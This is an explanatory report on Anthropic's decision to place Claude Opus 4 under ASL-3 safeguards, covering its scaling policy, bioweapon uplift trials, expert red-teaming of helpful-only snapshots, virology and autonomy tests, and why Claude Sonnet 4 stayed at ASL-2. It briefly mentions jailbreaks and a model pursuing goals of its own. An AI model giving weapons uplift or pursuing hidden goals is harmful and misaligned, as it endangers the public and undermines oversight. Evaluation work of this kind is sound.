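# Anthropic's Activation of AI Safety Level 3 Protections for Claude Opus 4

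## What Anthropic did in May 2025, and under what rule

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, released two large language models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4, the less capable of the two, received the same protections as every earlier Claude model, which Anthropic calls AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). Claude Opus 4 received a stricter set, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), because Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic science training make weapons capable of causing mass casualties, above all biological ones. The company had not concluded that the model could do this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the technical document that accompanied the release, calls the step a "precautionary, provisional action".

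Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report on the new safeguards, describes Claude Opus 4 as the company's first deployment under ASL-3. It does not claim that Anthropic was the first developer to publicly raise a model's safeguards under its own safety framework, which is plausible but harder to establish. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote in late August 2025 that until three months earlier AI companies had said their models lacked dangerous capabilities, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now all said their strongest models might have dangerous abilities in biology. That places the change around the release of Claude Opus 4, which fits the idea that Anthropic moved first. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks of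 this kind, and confirming that Anthropic was first would require checking each one's record.

### The policy and its levels

The rule comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy that ties the safeguards on a model to the dangerous capabilities the model may have. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, building on a general scheme from METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was in force when Claude Opus 4 was released, having taken effect eight days earlier. Its single amendment concerned which insiders the security measures must be able to stop.

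The policy pairs each Capability Threshold with Required Safeguards. A threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards no longer keep the risk acceptable, and the Required Safeguards are the standard that must apply once a model reaches it. The numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are names for these sets of safeguards. In the 2023 version they were also names for models, which has left some confusion. One reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic merely treats as if it had. Under version 2.2, Anthropic applies ASL-3 to a model that has reached a threshold or may have reached it, and the model itself is not said to reach ASL-3.

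Each AI Safety Level has a Deployment Standard and a Security Standard. The Deployment Standard governs how customers and Anthropic's own employees use a model, and aims to prevent catastrophic misuse. The Security Standard protects the model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, because anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic separates the two because some dangers call for only one of them. For example, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the policy would require the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written case that the company has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own, but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. The weapons threshold at issue with Claude Opus 4 requires both ASL-3 standards.

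ASL-2, the baseline, was already more than nothing. On the deployment side it obliged Anthropic to:

- publish an account of each significant new model's abilities and limits, and enforce a usage policy;
- train its models to refuse harmful requests, and run automated detection of misuse;
- filter the data in its fine-tuning products, through which customers adapt a model to their own purposes;
- keep channels open for reports of dangerous answers, and pay a bounty for universal jailbreaks, meaning prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field.

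The ASL-2 security standard called for measures likely to stop most opportunistic attackers, including supplier reviews, visitor logs, disk encryption, staff training and limits on where copies of the weights may be kept. A model under ASL-2 already refuses to help with weapons. ASL-3 differs in the opponents its safeguards must withstand. Its deployment measures must be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability, and its security measures must give strong protection against most attackers who try to steal the weights, including organised criminals and terrorist groups.

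### The weapons threshold

Anthropic calls the threshold CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly" help people with only a basic scientific or technical background, alone or in groups, to acquire, make or use such weapons. The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM). Anthropic was concerned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of harm, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

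The policy defines "significantly" by comparing what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model against what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. Anthropic assumes that the attackers have money and up to a year to work, but no specialised expertise at the start. Because the baseline predates rival models, a new model could cross the threshold even if it added little to what they already offer. Anthropic conceded in separate footnotes that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was uncertain where exactly to set the threshold. It keeps a list of specific capabilities that would trigger stronger measures, which it treats as sensitive and planned to share only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes.

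The policy is also slightly inconsistent. Its summary table describes help to create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, but the full definition uses *or* in place of *and*. Significant help with one stage would therefore be enough to meet the full definition.

### The decision rule, step by step

A new model goes through the following procedure.

1. Anthropic checks whether the model is "notably more capable" than the last one it assessed in full. Either of two things will do: a fourfold gain in effective compute (a measure that counts better algorithms as well as raw training computation), or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and similar techniques.
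2. If it is, Anthropic runs a comprehensive assessment. It has to map the likeliest routes to harm, run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw those skills out, and forecast how far results may improve before the next round. Since an attacker might jailbreak the model or steal it, the testers also work with versions that lack refusal training.
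3. Staff write a Capability Report, which makes the case that the threshold is still sufficiently far away. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee whose job is to see that the policy works, decide whether the case succeeds. Before deployment they share the decision with the board of directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy.
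4. If the case succeeds, ASL-2 stays in place. If it fails, Anthropic must act as though the model had crossed the threshold: it applies ASL-3, and it runs a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4.

The stricter safeguards apply unless Anthropic can show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Showing this is called "ruling out" the threshold, and showing that the model has crossed it is called "ruling it in". If Anthropic can do neither, the stricter safeguards still apply.

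Suppose tests could rate how much a model helps a would-be weapon-maker on a scale from 0 to 100, but only to within 10 points, and that the threshold was 70. This scale and its numbers are invented.

| Test reading | Where the true value may lie | What Anthropic can show | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 to 50 | The model is well below the threshold | ASL-2 |
| 65 | 55 to 75 | Neither that it is below nor that it is above | ASL-3 |
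| 85 | 75 to 95 | The model is above the threshold | ASL-3 |

The model measured at 65 probably falls short of the threshold, but it still gets ASL-3. The actual rule is stricter than the table because "sufficiently far below" includes some headroom for later improvement. A model measured at 58, with a true value of at most 68, could also fail to qualify for ASL-2. The ASL-3 label alone therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic knows a model is dangerous or is unsure about it. Anthropic anticipated in a footnote to the policy that there might be "a substantial period" in which models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still cannot rule out the risk.

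*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo's report for TIME on the day of the launch, quoted Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that Claude Opus 4 was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Kaplan said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky. He also told Perrigo that, according to Anthropic's modelling, a user might be able to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous influenza. Both remarks describe possibilities, though the one about synthesis sounds far more alarming.

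The follow-up assessment in the fourth step checks whether the model needs more protection than ASL-3 provides. ASL-3 does not aim to stop state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically. The policy justifies this by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to what such programmes can do. The test is a separate threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic ruled out this threshold for Claude Opus 4 and determined that the model did not need ASL-4, but it had not determined whether the model reached the lower threshold.

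### How Anthropic prepared the decision

The move to ASL-3 began with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic released under ASL-2, rather than with Claude Opus 4's test results. For that earlier decision, the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, wrote the Capability Report, and a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticised it. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the first results showed such complex patterns that the two teams went through several extra rounds of argument before they settled the question.

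Anthropic concluded that the model was sufficiently far from the threshold. But the model had improved in every field tested, and trial participants did somewhat better with it than without it (a gain called uplift) on proxy tasks, which stand in for steps in weapons work. In response, Anthropic sped up work on classifiers and monitoring, and warned of "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

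After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply the stricter protections to its next, most advanced model, whether or not it had established by then that they were needed. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before the policy might require them, and that it expected to have to revise them in use, so starting early would let it learn sooner. There was also a commercial reason. If a model had needed ASL-3 protections before they were ready, Anthropic would have had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for some subjects. If it couldn't, the policy would have required it to withdraw the model from use, or to delete the weights if the shortfall was in security. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan told Perrigo earlier that month, while Anthropic was still finishing the safeguards.

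Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks, and several outside testers told Anthropic that the model behaved in a qualitatively different way from any they had tried before. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic judged that it still did not need ASL-3.

Anthropic's announcement says that the company "proactively decided" on ASL-3 and that the RSP permits a higher standard than the company is sure it needs. This wording suggests that Anthropic had a choice, but that is less clear by the time of the release. According to the same announcement, the RSP requires a higher standard wherever Anthropic has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, and it had not determined this for Claude Opus 4. The two accounts are compatible because they apply at different times. In the weeks after Claude Sonnet 3.7, ASL-3 was optional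 for the next model. By 22 May, with the question still open, the policy did not allow a general release under ASL-2. The decision can fairly be called precautionary, but the policy already required much of that precaution.

"Provisional" means that Anthropic was still testing whether the baseline protections would have been enough, and that it might return Claude Opus 4 to ASL-2 if so. Kaplan described the same option to Perrigo. Anthropic explained that evaluations take longer as models get closer to a threshold.

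### A rule that Anthropic enforces on itself

No law required any of this. Perrigo pointed out that the RSP is a voluntary policy that Anthropic could change or abandon, that Anthropic itself judges whether it complies, and that a breach carries no outside penalty beyond damage to its reputation. Employees can report suspected breaches anonymously, and roughly once a year Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. If the policy's wording is unintentionally ambiguous, the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive decides what it means.

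In October 2024 Anthropic reported several ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. For example, one round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. The disclosure counts in the company's favour, though the company also decided for itself how much the lapses mattered.

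The policy itself can also change. In March 2025, less than two months before the release, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models for the level below. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that a commitment means little if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that changes follow a defined process, and they do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text before it takes effect. No one outside this group can veto a change. Under Version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its Required Safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protections and so creates a serious risk to which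 Anthropic's own models would add little. Anthropic has since rewritten the whole policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

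## The tests that left the question open for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic mainly tested for the danger that someone with a basic science education would use Claude Opus 4 to get through the long process of making a biological weapon, which at worst could cause a pandemic. Anthropic describes this process as a series of steps that require both knowledge and practical skill, often go wrong, and often include a bottleneck. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the new protections were adequate, says such a person would probably need the model's guidance for weeks or months, over dozens of queries. Anthropic was not concerned about the model giving out a single dangerous fact that a search engine can find.

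As the policy requires, Anthropic measured how much the model helped people beyond what they could do with the tools available in 2023. In practice, one test compared people who had the model with people who had only the internet, and several others compared the model's answers with those of human experts.

The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic itself tested only for biological ones. For chemical weapons, it relied on analysis by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, which has evaluated Claude models under a formal partnership since February 2024. To protect nuclear secrets, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level measurements and advice, and Anthropic does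 not publish the results. All the detailed public evidence on how close Claude Opus 4 came to the threshold is about biology.

### How Anthropic set up the tests

Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4, which are versions saved at different points in training. Some had the usual safety training, and others, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only" models, had no refusal training. In the automated tests, the model could also use search, research or biology software when a task required it, and Anthropic rewrote the prompts after studying where earlier attempts had failed.

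The snapshots had different strengths, so Anthropic compiled all their scores in the Capability Report, which went to the executives who made the decision. The system card mostly gives scores for the released model. It also omits some thresholds and results that Anthropic considers sensitive, although the company shared its complete assessment with its outside testers. The executives may therefore have seen somewhat more worrying results than the public did.

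Most of the tests were rule-out tests. If a model does badly on one of them, Anthropic can conclude that it lacks an ability a weapon-maker would need. Anthropic can conclude much less from a good score, because a model can answer exam questions about laboratory work and still be unable to guide a beginner through it. Rule-in tests are harder to run and usually involve human participants.

### The planning trial

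The test closest to the threat was a controlled trial in which each participant had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants only wrote plans and had no access to laboratory workflows. They came from SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply contract workers, and worked in groups of 8 to 10. The control group had basic internet resources. Another group had the internet and a version of Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, and could use the extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons for longer before it answers. Staff at Deloitte, a professional services firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric that covered the key steps.

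Human uplift trials were rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared seven AI developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

The control group scored 25% ± 13% on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%. Anthropic reports an uplift of 2.53, which is the ratio of the two averages, presumably before rounding. Every participant's plan had at least one critical failure, so none would have worked as written.

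In the previous round of testing, one Anthropic employee scored 91% with a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, yet Anthropic found critical mistakes in even the best plan. A plan can score highly by getting many of the steps right, but it won't produce a weapon if any essential step is wrong.

### What an uplift of 2.53 means

Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. With a control group at 25%, each level of uplift corresponds to a particular average score.

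| Uplift | Average score needed with the model | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | The model makes no difference |
| 2.53 | 63% | The result for Claude Opus 4 |
| 2.8 | 70% | The highest uplift that Anthropic considered acceptable |
| 4 | 100% | The highest uplift possible |
| 5 | 125% | Significant additional risk |

Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, 7 points below the acceptable limit of 70%. The stated margin of 13 points, taken at face value, gives a range of 50% to 76%, which includes the limit.

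Anthropic does not say what the ± figures in its account of the trial mean. If they describe the uncertainty of each group's average, the calculation above is right. They might instead be standard deviations, which describe how widely individual scores were spread, and the averages would then be more certain than the ± figures suggest. For a group of 8 to 10 people, a standard deviation of 13 points gives a conventional 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 11 points on either side of the average. The top of that interval is at least 72%, so the limit still falls inside it.

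The control group's average was uncertain too, and the uplift was sensitive to it. If that group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 2.86, just over the limit. With a control average of 30%, the uplift would have been 2.1. With so few participants, the trial couldn't reliably distinguish a result of 2.5 from one of 2.8. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* had described similar trials in the previous round as "small experiments".

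If scores stop at 100%, no model can reach the upper limit, an uplift of 5, unless the control group averages 20% or less. Anthropic also gave an alternative, "raw uplift ≥ 0.8", without defining it. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, the group with the model would have needed to average 105%, which is also impossible. If it means an average score of 80%, the target was possible, and the group using Claude Opus 4 fell 17 points short. The trials of Claude Sonnet 3.7 give the second reading some support, because Anthropic had specified in advance that an average of 80% in the group with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities.

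The mismatch probably comes from how Anthropic chose the limits. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic attributes them to an analysis of "real-world" uplift but does not explain how it derived them. A beginner trying to make a weapon without help would presumably have a very small chance of success, which could easily grow fivefold. Scores on a rubric that gives partial credit for a written plan start from 25%, which leaves much less room for an increase.

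Anthropic called its use of these limits conservative. Writing a plan doesn't require materials, manual skill or persistence after failures, so an uplift of 2.8 on paper should mean less than the same uplift in practice. That reasoning supports the lower limit, which decides whether Anthropic can rule out the threshold, but the fivefold limit had no practical use in this trial.

The result also depends on the grading rubric. In February 2025 Anthropic reported an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Deloitte later updated the rubric, which lowered that figure to 1.53. Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 on the comparable scale, a large increase for one model generation. A change in grading can therefore move the result by more than the gap between Claude Opus 4's score and the acceptable limit.

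Claude Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8, so on a literal reading it passed. But Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". This fits the policy, which requires a model to be well clear of the threshold.

### Expert red-teaming and the virology tasks

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers. Deloitte staff with extensive biosecurity experience spent three days in long conversations with helpful-only and standard versions of the model. The test had no pass mark, and the experts wrote a report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harm.

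The experts found "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway", but also critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding. This is the most direct evidence against a rule-out, because the experts were judging the same question that Anthropic had to decide. It is hard for outsiders to weigh, because Anthropic published only a short summary of the report, and the summary does not identify which parts of the process had become riskier.

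Anthropic also gave the model two long virology tasks, developed with Deloitte, the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio and the scientific contractor Signature Science, to complete by itself with software tools. The tasks tested whether a model could plan a realistic multi-step process and write the laboratory protocols for it, and full success meant getting every subtask right. A score below 50% would help to rule out the threshold, and a score above 80% would count towards ruling it in. A score in between would require further evaluation.

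Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one task and 0.720 on the other. Although 0.83 is above the 80% threshold, Anthropic concluded only that the two results raised its level of concern. It doesn't explain why it drew no stronger conclusion. One plausible reason is that an automated test cannot measure what a beginner could do with the model's help.

The scoring was also generous. The 0.83 is a "max of 5" score, which appears to mean the best of five attempts, and the 0.720 is a "pass@5" score, which normally counts success in any of five attempts. Generous scoring makes sense for a rule-out test, since Anthropic wanted to know whether the ability was clearly absent. But it makes the scores less useful for estimating how much help a beginner would get, because a beginner might not know which of five answers to trust.

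Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did substantially better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the same tasks. The improvement looks modest next to the 69.7% Anthropic had reported for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February on a task of the same kind, but that figure can't be on the same scale. Claude Sonnet 4 scored less than 69.7% on both of the newer tasks, yet according to Anthropic it did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on each, so the tasks or the scoring must have changed.

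### Tests of knowledge and skill

The remaining four tests gave less cause for concern, though partly because some of them could no longer give much information.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has questions that combine text with images. Anthropic used the test's hardest form, in which the model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Human experts average 22.1%, and Anthropic set that as the threshold. Claude Opus 4 scored above it and slightly higher than Claude Sonnet 3.7. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts, so Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning that models already score too high for it to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

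Anthropic had already reached the same view of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse, stating in February that it no longer considered it a valid rule-out test. Anthropic used the four parts most relevant to laboratory biology and set the threshold at human-level performance on all of them. Claude Opus 4 matched or beat the human baseline on three parts and fell well short on the fourth, which involves interpreting scientific figures. It therefore missed the threshold, but a weakness in reading figures provides little protection against misuse.

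Deloitte staff also wrote 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4's answers with those given in summer 2024 by people with STEM degrees, people with degrees in the field and people with doctorates in it. The threshold was expert-level performance on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27. The model did better than the experts on 17.

This test gave the clearest sign that the new model had not improved in this kind of knowledge, since Anthropic gives a score of 18 for both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its predecessor. But Anthropic had limited trust in the test because people graded the answers by hand and their grading varied. The February system card gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a score of 17, and the system card published three months later gave the same model 18. A one-question difference between models is therefore not meaningful, though grading is less likely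 to explain a gap of ten from the threshold.

The last test, also from SecureBio, measured whether a model could produce a workable design for a dangerous virus that would also get past the checks companies make before they synthesise DNA for a customer. Anthropic ran it with 10 pathogens. To reach the threshold, a model had to succeed completely with at least one of them against multiple screening methods. Every model Anthropic tested could produce workable designs or designs that evaded screening, but none could produce a design that did both. All of them therefore fell short of the threshold, and this result doesn't depend on a human grader's judgement of an essay.

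### Why the mixture blocked a rule-out

Set side by side, the results look like this.

| Test | Against Anthropic's threshold | Against Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Just inside the acceptable limit | Clearly up |
| Expert red-teaming | No fixed threshold | Up in parts of the process |
| Virology task 1 | Above the rule-in line | Clearly up |
| Virology task 2 | Between the two lines | Clearly up |
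| Virology Capabilities Test | Above, but saturated | Slightly up |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on three parts of four | Up on three parts |
| Knowledge questions | Well below | Flat |
| DNA screening evasion | Below | No clear overall change |

To rule out the threshold, Anthropic needed good evidence that the model lacked something a beginner would need, so a simple majority of these results would not have settled the matter. The two tests based mainly on exam-style biology had become too easy to provide that evidence. The knowledge questions could have provided it, but Anthropic doubted their reliability. The screening test found a limit, but only in one part of a long process. The planning trial, the red-teaming and the virology tasks, which most resembled the actual threat, all showed clear improvement.

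The evidence also did not show that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold. All participants in the planning trial made critical failures, and the experts still found serious errors. The Stack, a technology news site, concluded from the same results that "the risks remain low", which could be true without contradicting Anthropic's decision. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) raised a more basic doubt about whether such tests measure real danger at all.

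Anthropic had no formula for combining the results, as its decision about Claude Sonnet 3.7 shows. That model had also beaten the experts in virology, scored between the two lines on its virology task and given participants some uplift, yet Anthropic judged it to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Three months later, Claude Opus 4 showed larger gains of the same sort, and Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion. The change is reasonable, but Anthropic made it by weighing the evidence rather than by applying a cutoff set in advance.

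### How Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

Anthropic also had to rule out the higher weapons threshold, which concerns helping state programmes, for example by designing new weapons or greatly speeding up existing work. Anthropic called its thinking about this threat preliminary. Its three kinds of test dealt more with originality and expert-level research than with getting a beginner through known steps.

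For one of these tests, SecureBio wrote questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless biological systems, as a safe stand-in for inventing a new weapon. Claude Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, against 0.41 ± 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic took this as only weak evidence that the model's abilities had not jumped, because the test had no clear pass mark and no finished human baseline. SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score only about 10%, far below both models. Anthropic also warned that if each model only has to perform similarly to the previous one, a series of small gains could carry the models past an important threshold without anyone noticing.

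When Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question, Claude Opus 4's score rose to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average, arguing that an attacker couldn't tell which answers were correct. The argument is fair, but it is somewhat inconsistent with using best-of-five scores in the virology tasks.

Anthropic also worked with Faculty.ai, an AI company, on six tasks in computational biology that required specialist software and large databases. On four of them, every model scored clearly below the threshold for concern. Half of the Claude 4 models' outputs exceeded that threshold on one of the remaining tasks, and a substantial number did on the other. The tasks were meant to measure original analysis, but the models could find answers in the scientific literature or recall them from training, so Anthropic discounted some of the high scores. It said it planned to develop better tasks.

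Finally, an expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days questioning several helpful-only snapshots about inventing and designing weapons. The expert found some uplift in at least one place, but found the snapshots no better overall than a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had been far from the ASL-4 threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to give experts a substantially concerning amount of help.

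Each of these tests is fairly weak on its own, and the red-teaming depended on one person. But their results agree, and they had to meet an easier standard than the one for ASL-3. A model that still makes critical errors when it helps beginners with known methods is unlikely to transform a state's weapons programme. None of the three tests showed the marked improvement that Anthropic saw in the planning trial.

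Anthropic had to check one other threshold, which the system card calls "ASL-4 autonomy". A model reaches it if it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

The model had clearly become a better engineer. In its best run it made a piece of performance-critical code about 73 times faster, a record for that test, and it crossed the threshold in one attempt at training a simulated four-legged robot to move. It fell short elsewhere:

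- It passed an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult software problems, where the threshold was more than half.
- Its compiler for an unfamiliar programming language passed 64% of the basic tests and 9% of the advanced ones, against a threshold of 90%.
- It scored 0.355 on a set of research tasks modelled on Anthropic's own work, well below the 0.6 at which the company would have looked more closely.

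Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored higher on those research tasks, at 0.440. Anthropic suspected this was partly because it had written the prompts for the older model. If so, the test understated what Claude Opus 4 could do. The gap to 0.6 is large enough that better prompts might not have closed it.

Anthropic also asked four of its technical staff to try the model on their own research for more than two hours each. To rule out the threshold, fewer than half had to believe it could fully replace a junior researcher, and their median estimate of how much it raised their productivity had to be below threefold. None of the four thought it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic reported some productivity gains but did not publish the median estimate.

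## Why Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at the lower level

Claude Sonnet 4 went through the same biology tests as Claude Opus 4, but on the day of the release Anthropic announced that it had ruled out any need for ASL-3 protections on Sonnet 4, the less capable model. This is a strong claim, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) keeps a model at ASL-2 only if it is well below the ASL-3 threshold. The policy requires this margin because a customer could fine-tune the model, or a thief could steal it, in the months after the tests.

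### The case for ruling out the threshold

The clearest numbers come from the planning trial, in which participants who used Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11% on average, against 25% for the control group. Anthropic reports this as an uplift of 1.70, slightly above the 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. The acceptable limit was an uplift of 2.8, which would have required an average score of 70%. Claude Sonnet 4's average was 28 points below that, and even the top of the stated margin was 53%.

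An error in the control group's average could still distort the ratio. If that group had averaged 15%, Claude Sonnet 4's uplift would have been 2.8. The control group's stated margin of 13 points allows for an average that low, but it is near the bottom of the range. Claude Opus 4 would have reached the same uplift with a control average less than 3 points lower than the one reported, so the result for Claude Sonnet 4 is much more secure.

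The biosecurity experts from Deloitte found Claude Sonnet 4 similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Claude Opus 4. They noted some improvement in parts of acquiring and developing a weapon, but not enough to increase harm, and the model still made critical errors. Their opinion is the most direct evidence on the decision, as it was for Claude Opus 4.

The tests of knowledge and skill mostly pointed the same way:

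- On the Virology Capabilities Test, Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower than Claude Sonnet 3.7, though still above the human experts.
- It did better than experts on 17 of the 33 questions about biological weapons, exactly as many as Claude Opus 4 and well short of the threshold of 27.
- On LAB-Bench it beat Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three parts of four and was approaching human level.
- It never produced a workable virus design that also got past DNA screening.
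- It averaged 0.37 ± 0.08 on the questions about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, where Claude Sonnet 3.7 had averaged 0.41 ± 0.1. Taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised its score to 0.74.

Claude Sonnet 4 therefore seemed slightly more useful to someone trying to build a weapon than a model Anthropic had cleared in February, and much less useful than Claude Opus 4.

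### Where the case is weaker

Claude Sonnet 4's scores on the two long virology tasks are harder to reconcile with a rule-out. It scored 0.55 on one and 0.635 on the other. Both fall between the rule-out threshold of 0.50 and the rule-in threshold of 0.80, a range that called for further evaluation. Anthropic's only comment on what these scores imply is that the model "remains below our rule-in threshold".

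Staying below the rule-in line is not enough for a model to qualify for ASL-2. In *Claude 4 You*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approved of the decision on Claude Opus 4 for this reason: "What matters is what we can rule out, not what we can rule in." By the same reasoning, the relevant line for Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.50, and the model was above it on both tasks.

The generous best-of-five scoring partly justifies Anthropic's decision to disregard the lower threshold. For the second task, Anthropic also reported the highest performance across several snapshots, and it used a version without refusal training for a portion that the main model refused. A score of 0.635 over five attempts could correspond to a much lower success rate on a single attempt. That rate would be about 18% if every part of the task were equally hard, and as high as 63.5% only if the model always solved the same parts and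 never solved the others. But Anthropic applied both thresholds to scores calculated this way, so the generous scoring doesn't explain why it could disregard the lower one.

A better defence is that a score between the two thresholds only required more evidence, and Anthropic had some from the red-teaming and the planning trial. Both tested for the threat more directly than an automated task could. However, participants in the planning trial used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic says "was likely less capable", so the trial probably understated how much the released model would help.

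Only a large difference between the snapshot and the released model would change the conclusion. The released model would have had to average 21 points more than the snapshot to match Claude Opus 4's 63%. Claude Sonnet 3.7's uplift of 1.53 corresponds to an average of about 38% against the same control group, so the snapshot scored only about 4 points higher than that model. A gain five times as large between two versions of one model would be surprising. An 8-point gain would be more plausible, but it would put the uplift at 2.0, still closer to Claude Sonnet 3.7 than to Claude Opus 4.

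Anthropic called these trial results initial and said it planned further analysis and testing, which it did not expect to change the decision. It revised the system card in July and September 2025 but listed no new trial results among the changes. Claude Opus 4 was also awaiting more testing, but it had ASL-3 protections in the meantime, while Claude Sonnet 4 had ASL-2. This difference is justified only if Claude Sonnet 4 was already clearly below the threshold. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic leaned towards caution when it was unsure whether it could rule out the risk, so the company must have been sure about Claude Sonnet 4.

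Much of that confidence came from the comparison with Claude Sonnet 3.7. If the earlier model was sufficiently far below the threshold, a model that performs about the same should be too. This is reasonable for one step from model to model, but any mistake about Claude Sonnet 3.7 carries over to Claude Sonnet 4, and the decision about Claude Sonnet 3.7 had taken several extra rounds of internal argument. Claude Sonnet 4 also came a little closer to the threshold. Anthropic had warned about small gains of this kind in its tests for the higher weapons threshold.

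In the system card, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 4's improvements "remained below the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", but in its report on the new safeguards it made the stronger claim that they "did not approach" those thresholds. The system card's wording fits the evidence better. The results give good reason to think that Claude Sonnet 4 was much less dangerous than Claude Opus 4 and roughly as dangerous as Claude Sonnet 3.7, but they are weaker evidence that it was far from the thresholds.

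### A judgement that published cutoffs could not predict

An outsider could not have worked out from Anthropic's published cutoffs alone which level each model would get. The table compares where the two models fell.

| Test | Anthropic's cutoff | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 in the same zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 or less is acceptable | 1.70 | Yes |
| Virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.55 | No, above 0.80 |
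| Virology task 2 | Below 0.50 rules out, above 0.80 rules in | 0.635 | Yes |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above | Yes |
| Knowledge questions | 27 of 33 | 17 | Yes |
| DNA screening evasion | Full success with one pathogen | None | Yes |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on all four parts | Not reached | Yes |

The two models fall in different zones only on the first virology task, and Anthropic did not treat even that result as decisive for Claude Opus 4. The two decisions make sense only if Anthropic weighed the distance from each cutoff, the trend since the previous model and the experts' opinions.

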